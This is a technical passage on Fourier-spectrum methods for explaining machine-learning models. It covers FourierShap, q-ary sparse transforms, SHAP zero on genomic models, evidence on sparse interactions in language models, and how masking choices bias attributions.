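The earlier formula needs only a small change. Let x* be the input to explain, x a background point, and D the set of features on which they differ. Keeping or removing a feature outside D has no effect, because its bit is the same either way. On each mask, the parity function of S therefore equals χ_S(x) times the parity of the kept features in S ∩ D, the part of S that lies in D. With H(S) for the Fourier coefficients of the model, the SHAP value of feature i is

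−2 · average over x of Σ H(S) · χ_S(x)/|S ∩ D|

where the sum covers every S for which S ∩ D contains i and has an odd number of members. This is equivalent to the closed form that Gorji and colleagues prove. The number of steps grows as n times the number of background points times the number of coefficients. With 40 features, 40 background points and 1,000 coefficients, that is about 1.6 million, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

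The choice of background affects the Shapley values. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, "never" and "fails", and the same four scores as before. If the only background point has neither word, each word gets +0.5. If the background contains all four combinations, the contribution of "never" is 0.5 for the point with neither word, 2 for the point with only "fails", and 0 for the two points that already contain "never". Its Shapley value is the average of these four contributions, 0.625.

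This version of SHAP fills in the removed features without regard to the ones that remain. Conditional SHAP instead fills them in with values that are likely given the remaining features. Conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. FourierShap does not calculate conditional SHAP values, and Gorji and colleagues leave this to future work.

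### Speed and accuracy of FourierShap

For decision trees, the recursion behind ProxySPEX gives the exact spectrum without queries. For other models, Gorji and colleagues recover an approximate spectrum with the hashing algorithm of Amrollahi and colleagues.

They tested the method on three protein datasets, with 13, 80 and 236 binary features, and a dataset of graphics-processor settings with 40. The models were neural networks for the datasets with 13 and 40 features and tree ensembles for the other two. In the first set of tests, they treated all four models as black boxes. They measured accuracy by comparing the results with those of KernelSHAP, the standard sampling method, run with enough samples to converge.

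FourierShap was 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegShap, an improved version of KernelSHAP. On the neural networks it was 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLift and more accurate, although DeepLift has access to the network's internal activations. The closest competitor was FastSHAP, which trains a separate neural network to output SHAP values directly. At similar speeds, FourierShap was more accurate in three of the four settings. FourierShap can also use the same spectrum with any background dataset, while FastSHAP needs new training for each one. Training it for four of them took between 22 minutes and 10 hours.

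These speedups cover only the second step, calculating SHAP values from the spectrum. Each test explained at most 40 inputs, so including the time to recover the spectrum could change the comparison considerably. The smallest dataset also has only 8,192 possible inputs, few enough to compute the exact spectrum with an ordinary transform.

In the second set of tests, Gorji and colleagues read the spectra directly from random forests of 20 trees. On the datasets with 13 and 40 features, FourierShap was about ten or more times faster than TreeSHAP, the classic method for trees, at every depth from three to eight. On the two larger datasets, its advantage shrank as the trees got deeper, because deeper trees have many more coefficients. The timed version dropped small coefficients but kept at least 99.95 percent of the total squared weight, and its results matched TreeSHAP's with an R² of at least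 0.99.

Dropping coefficients is less risky when the background is broad. If the background consists of all possible inputs, the formula simplifies to the sum of H(S) · χ_S(x*)/|S| over every S that contains i. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error in a SHAP value over random inputs is then at most the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves a similar bound for other orthonormal expansions. The error on a particular input can still be large even when the average error is small.

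### From bits to letters

Gorji and colleagues encode categorical inputs with one bit for each possible value. Their 80-bit dataset describes four positions in a protein, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids. There are 160,000 such sequences but about 10^24 strings of 80 bits. Nearly all the strings that a sparse transform queries assign several amino acids to a position, or none. The recovered spectrum therefore mostly describes the model's outputs on strings that don't represent any protein sequence.

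The algorithm in *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions*, called q-SFT, works with the letters directly. It numbers the q possible letters from 0 to q − 1, so A, C, G and T in DNA become 0, 1, 2 and 3. The complex number ω = e^(2πi/q) takes the place of −1, and a string k of n numbers from 0 to q − 1 takes the place of the subset:

F(k) = q^(−n) · Σ_x f(x) · ω^(−⟨k,x⟩)

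Here ⟨k,x⟩ is the sum of the products k_i · x_i. The positions where k is nonzero are the ones that interact. Each pair of positions now has (q − 1)² coefficients, which is 9 for DNA and 361 for proteins, because the joint effect can depend on which letters occupy the two positions.

Hashing and peeling work as they do for bits, except that the arithmetic is modulo q, so every query is a valid sequence. Shifting position i by one letter multiplies a coefficient by ω^(k_i), so in a noiseless singleton, one such shift reveals the whole number k_i. The number of queries grows as s · n, while the number of possible sequences grows as q^n, reaching about 1.1 trillion for 20 positions of DNA.

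q-SFT gives every position the same alphabet. Medical records, for instance, may combine a feature with two values and another with five, and padding the smaller alphabet creates invalid inputs again. *Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions* introduces GFast, which allows a different alphabet at each position. On models of heart disease and protein fitness, it needed up to 13 times fewer samples than existing algorithms that use one alphabet size throughout.

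SHAP values again follow by formula. Suppose the background consists of all possible sequences, each equally likely. Averaging over the letters at a missing position cancels every term that involves that position, so a term contributes only when all its positions are known. The Shapley value then divides the term equally among them:

SHAP value of position i = Σ F(k) · ω^⟨k,x⟩/|k|, over all k with k_i ≠ 0

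where x is the sequence to explain and |k| is the number of non-zero entries in k.

### SHAP zero on biological sequences

*SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to TIGER, which predicts how well a guide RNA works; inDelphi, which predicts how cells repair cut DNA; and Tranception, which predicts the fitness of proteins. SHAP zero recovers each model's spectrum once and uses it to explain every later sequence.

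SHAP zero's initial computation takes a long time, and its times in the table include each sequence's share of that time. The last column gives an estimate of how many sequences a user must explain before SHAP zero becomes faster overall than KernelSHAP. It equals SHAP zero's total time divided by KernelSHAP's time per sequence.

| Model | Queries | Time per sequence, SHAP zero | Time per sequence, KernelSHAP | Break-even |
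|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 6 million | 6.5 seconds | 109 seconds | about 62 sequences |
| inDelphi | 4 million | 40 minutes | 55 minutes | about 61 sequences |
| Tranception | 800,000 | 5.2 minutes | 17.7 minutes | about 59 sequences |

(The estimate for Tranception assumes that the average covers 200 sequences.)

SHAP zero's speed advantage depends on how many sequences there are to explain. The TIGER experiment had 1,038, and SHAP zero was about 17 times faster. The inDelphi experiment had only 84, not far above the number at which SHAP zero becomes faster, and it saved about a quarter of the time. SHAP zero needs many more sequences to become faster than methods that use a model's internal workings, with more than 25,000 required on TIGER.

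SHAP zero also scores interactions. In TIGER, the important ones reflect the amount of G and C in the seed region, a part of the guide RNA especially important for binding. In inDelphi, they involve short motifs that occur on both sides of the cut. Cells often repair such a cut by joining the two copies and deleting the DNA between them, so neither copy should matter much without the other. Biologists already knew of this repair mechanism, so the result is a useful check that the recovered interactions are meaningful. For a user with fewer than 60 sequences, such interactions are the main reason to run millions of queries, because KernelSHAP scores only single positions.

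## Whether real models have sparse spectra and whether masking reveals them

A short list of Fourier coefficients can explain a model only if those coefficients account for most of the variance of f. The model's behavior on masked inputs must also be relevant to its behavior on the original input, which is what the user usually wants to understand. Theory gives some reason to expect trained networks to have low-degree spectra, but much less reason to expect sparse ones.

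### Why networks tend toward low degree

The average sensitivity of f is the sum of the influences of all its features. A subset of three features adds its squared coefficient to three influences, so

average sensitivity = Σ_S |S| · F(S)²

Low average sensitivity implies that most of the variance lies in small subsets. For example, if f has variance 1 and average sensitivity 3, subsets of ten or more features account for at most 30 percent of the variance.

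Transformers, the networks behind language models, seem to favor such functions even before training. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, when both had random weights. With weights drawn uniformly, the transformers were far more likely than the LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the random weights used in practice, both types had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. Training may add to this tendency. Belis and colleagues describe the hypothesis that neural networks learn the smoother components of a function before the more rapidly changing ones.

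*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation. It proves that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, tiny random changes to its parameters substantially change its outputs on long inputs. A transformer can compute the parity of all its input bits, but only with isolated parameter settings that training is unlikely to find.

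Such theorems are a poor guide to inputs of ordinary length. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) consider inputs on which no single bit flip changes the output. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely does not compute a function with too few of these, and they conclude that transformers cannot learn such a function. Parity has no such inputs, but neither does the function that copies the first bit, and Hahn and Rofin report that transformers learn that function well in practice. Both theories also concern strings of two symbols, while a masked review has a different word at each position.

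Some tasks also require high sensitivity. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a graph-searching task in which changing one token of the query changes the answer completely.

A function that transformers learn easily can still have a spectrum that is far from sparse. Suppose f is +1 if a mask keeps at least 51 of 101 words and −1 otherwise. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn this kind of majority vote. Its average sensitivity is only about 8, compared with 101 for parity. The 101 single-word coefficients account for 64 percent of the variance, the 166,650 triples for another 11 percent, and larger subsets for the rest. Adding 1,000 triples to a surrogate built from single words would raise its R² by less than 0.001. A sentiment classifier that weighs many mildly positive words against many mildly negative ones could behave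 much like this.

### Counts of interactions in language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, address sparsity directly. Kang and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that a few interactions drive the outputs of language models. Its theorem concerns AND terms, not Fourier coefficients, and limits the number of sizable terms under three conditions:

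- No AND term has more than M features.
- The average output rises as masks keep more features.
- The average output does not fall too steeply as features are removed. Measured from the fully masked input, the average with m′ features is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m, for some constant p.

Two of these conditions concern how the model behaves on masked inputs, so the theorem does not cover a model that behaves erratically on them. Ren and colleagues tested three language models on sentences from the SQuAD dataset, using ten words from each sentence as features. The average output rose as expected for 85 to 90 percent of the sentences, and p was about 0.9 to 1.5. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 subsets had AND terms at least 5 percent as large as the largest.

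The measured counts are better evidence than the theorem. Ren and colleagues calculated the theorem's limit with M set to 9, which excludes only the term with all ten words. The limit still averaged between 184 and 293 terms, up to 29 percent of all subsets.

Counting the terms above a threshold can be misleading, because the terms below it may add up to a large total. If 970 small terms each had 1 percent of the largest term's size and the same sign, their sum would be almost ten times the largest term. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) checked for this by keeping only the largest 3 or 5 percent of the interactions. These reproduced the language model's outputs on all the masked inputs with little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that most interactions were close to zero, across several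 models and datasets.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, extended the evidence to newer open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They report 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, again with ten words as features. But they describe f with both AND and OR terms, and split f between them so that few terms are large. Ten words give 2,046 such terms to fit only 1,024 outputs, so some of the sparsity comes from this freedom. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), which found about 20 to 80 salient interactions in earlier networks, also recommends separating out OR terms to shorten the list.

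A short list of AND terms implies a short list of Fourier coefficients only if the terms contain few words. With ten words as features, 40 ANDs of three words each affect at most 96 of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients, while 40 ANDs of eight words each could affect 1,008. Ren and colleagues found that terms with many words were usually close to zero, which is encouraging for Fourier methods.

These experiments did not include long inputs, and a sparse spectrum for ten words does not show that the spectrum for 300 words is sparse. Lou and colleagues also left out larger models and closed ones because of the cost. More independent evidence would also help, since Quanshi Zhang co-wrote three of these papers, including Ren's and Lou's.

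### Where the missing variance could be

Kang and colleagues measured Fourier spectra on full-length inputs, but their surrogates left 29 percent of the variance unexplained on the longest reviews and 33 to 52 percent on DROP. If the model is deterministic, this variance must come from coefficients that SPEX missed or estimated badly. They could be moderately large coefficients that more queries would reveal, many tiny ones, or coefficients on subsets of more than five features, which SPEX's decoder cannot return. A low R² therefore does not by itself show that the spectrum is dense. Likewise, the fact that SPEX finds mostly small subsets is weak evidence that the spectrum has low degree.

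Butler and colleagues provide evidence that part of the gap comes from using too few queries. ProxySPEX's R² kept rising over the whole range of mask budgets they tried, while the R² of LASSO on single features leveled off, so the additional masks were revealing interactions. Their results don't show how high ProxySPEX's R² would go with more masks.

A modified version of the Goldreich-Levin pair test could narrow down the sizes of the subsets the surrogate misses. The test draws a random mask and makes a second by redrawing each bit with probability 1/2. It runs the model and the surrogate on both masks, multiplies the surrogate's two errors, and averages the product over many pairs. A missing subset S contributes its squared coefficient times 2^(−|S|) to the average. If the errors have mean 0 and variance 1, the average is 0.5 if they come only from single features, 0.25 if they come only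 from pairs, and at most 0.016 if they come only from subsets of six or more.

With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.01. An average near 0.25 would suggest that a larger query budget or a regression on pairs could improve the surrogate, while an average near zero would suggest larger subsets. The test cannot distinguish a hundred missing pairs from many thousands of tiny ones, but it needs only 20,000 queries and no list of candidate subsets.

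### What random masks reveal about the original text

A uniformly random mask of a 1,000-word text keeps 500 words on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Only about one mask in seven billion keeps 600 or more, so a test on 10,000 random masks will almost certainly include none. R² on such masks measures how well a surrogate predicts the model's response to texts with about half the words missing. This R² would hardly change if the model behaved differently on texts that keep at least 60 percent of their words.

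A reader who sees only every other word can recognize "wonderful" and "boring" but often cannot follow the syntax. If random masking also makes a language model rely on isolated words, its spectrum under masking may be simpler than its behavior on the original text.

Random masks also rarely keep a long phrase whole, so an AND of many words adds almost nothing to the variance of the model's output, even if it affects the output on the original text as much as any single word does. A low-degree spectrum under random masking therefore partly reflects the choice of masks and does not show that the model ignores long phrases.

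### How the replacement changes the explanation

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example of how unfamiliar inputs can mislead a model. An image classifier correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan, but changes its answer to "healthy" when parts of the image away from the tumor are blacked out. They call this systematic distortion missingness bias and report that its severity depends strongly on the fraction of features removed, which is a concern for methods that remove half of them.

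*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this matters even though masking is a real intervention on the model. Suppose a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word in an input leaves a placeholder that never appeared in training. The model's score for that placeholder depends largely on accidents such as the random initial weights, yet every explanation compares a word's score with the placeholder's. The comparison is accurate about what the model does, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

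The choice of replacement therefore matters, because each method defines a different f and can produce different coefficients. In "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A placeholder marks the missing word, which the model may partly infer from context. Blurring an image patch hides its details but leaves its color, so a basketball may still be recognizable from the orange blob. Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor changes to the removal process produced very different explanations.

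Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words, including deletion, a special token, and averaging over plausible replacements. Some produced inputs closer to the training data than others, but training the model on masked texts helped much more. They added a copy of each training text with 50 to 95 percent of its words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. This works well for developers who can retrain their model, but it does not explain the existing model, because the retrained one is a different function. Users of a closed model cannot retrain it.

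Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. They fit a linear function plus a constant to map the class scores on masked inputs to the model's original predictions. This reduced missingness bias on medical images, text and tables, and improved LIME and SHAP explanations in tests on brain scans. But the fit rewards keeping the original answer even when the mask has removed the evidence for it.

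The correction would also do little for a Fourier explanation of a single score. If it replaces a score z with wz + b, it multiplies every coefficient by w and then adds b to the empty set's coefficient. The ranking of interactions stays the same, and any interactions that masking created remain. A more useful check is to run the analysis with two different replacements for the masked features and trust only the interactions that appear in both.

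The problem is much smaller when the features are training examples, because a classifier trained on half of the images is still an ordinary classifier given ordinary inputs.

### Staying closer to the original input

Removal tests show that some of what a surrogate learns from half-empty inputs carries over to nearly complete ones. Butler and colleagues used surrogates fitted to random masks to choose which features to remove from the full input. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output more than removing LASSO's on all four of their datasets, by over 20 percent according to their summary. But the test mainly checks whether a surrogate picks influential features, so a surrogate can pass even if it badly misjudges how much the output will change. Removal also still means replacing features with placeholders or something similar.

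Coarser features, such as sentences, also help, because the remaining sentences are grammatical and a document with some sentences missing may still read naturally. But the analysis then cannot detect interactions within a sentence, such as the one between "never" and "fails". Masking still removes half of the document on average, and in HotpotQA Kang and colleagues replaced the removed sentences with placeholders.

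Another option is to select a few words as features and leave the rest of the text alone, as Lou and colleagues do. With ten features in a 300-word text, a random mask removes five words on average, and the full transform takes only 1,024 queries. This works well for testing a suspected interaction, but it can't find interactions that involve words outside the selection.

An experimenter could also keep all the words as features but remove fewer at a time, much as LIME gives more weight to masks close to the original input. If each of 1,000 words has a 95 percent chance of being kept, a mask removes about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. But the parity functions are not orthogonal under these masks, so the squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance. The exact transforms behind SPEX's bins also depend on evenly weighted masks.

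Replacing the parities in the regression with different basis functions can restore orthogonality. The function for each subset is the product of its features' mask bits, after subtracting 0.95 from each bit and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.218. But a kept feature then has the value 0.23 and a removed one −4.36, so a few rare masks have a very large effect on the estimates.

Interactions also become harder to observe. Among 10,000 such masks, about 25 remove both members of a given pair, and only one or two remove all three members of a given triple. With uniform masks, the numbers are 2,500 and 1,250. Masks close to the original text are more relevant to it, but they reveal much less about the effect of removing several features together.

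### What a coefficient can explain

A coefficient describes how the model's output depends on the mask, not how the model computes that output. Two networks that give the same output on every mask have identical spectra, even if they work differently inside. Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, and leave how the model computes with them to methods that examine its internals.

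Ren and colleagues treat AND interactions as primitive inference patterns that the network encodes. They support this by showing that the interactions reproduce the output on every masked input. But every function, even one with random values, has an exact AND expansion, so an exact match is not evidence about the network. A short list of interactions that matches closely is more informative, because most functions do not have one. Even then, the same outputs also have a Fourier expansion with different subsets and signs, and the outputs do not show that the network uses either. Ren and colleagues themselves say it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network.

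Comparing models can help show which interactions are worth studying. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models predicting the same word from the same prompt. Two models typically shared 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one of them. The shared interactions tended to be stronger and to involve fewer words. Among the more advanced models, they accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the prediction score by the paper's measure. That measure adds up the positive and negative effects within the shared and unshared groups before comparing them, so it gives little weight to unshared interactions that cancel on the full prompt, even though they may not cancel when some words are removed. The shared interactions are probably more reliable clues to how models respond to the text, but they do not identify a particular internal mechanism because they appear in networks with different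 architectures.

Even an accurate list of coefficients can be hard to use by hand. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions manually can be slow, and their surrogates for reviews of at least 64 words have about 80 to 120 coefficients on average. To find the predicted effect of deleting one word from the full text, a reader has to find every subset containing that word, add the coefficients of the odd-sized subsets, subtract those of the even-sized ones, and double the result. For "never" in the two-word example, this gives 2 × (−0.25 − 0.75) = −2, the correct fall from +1 to −1.
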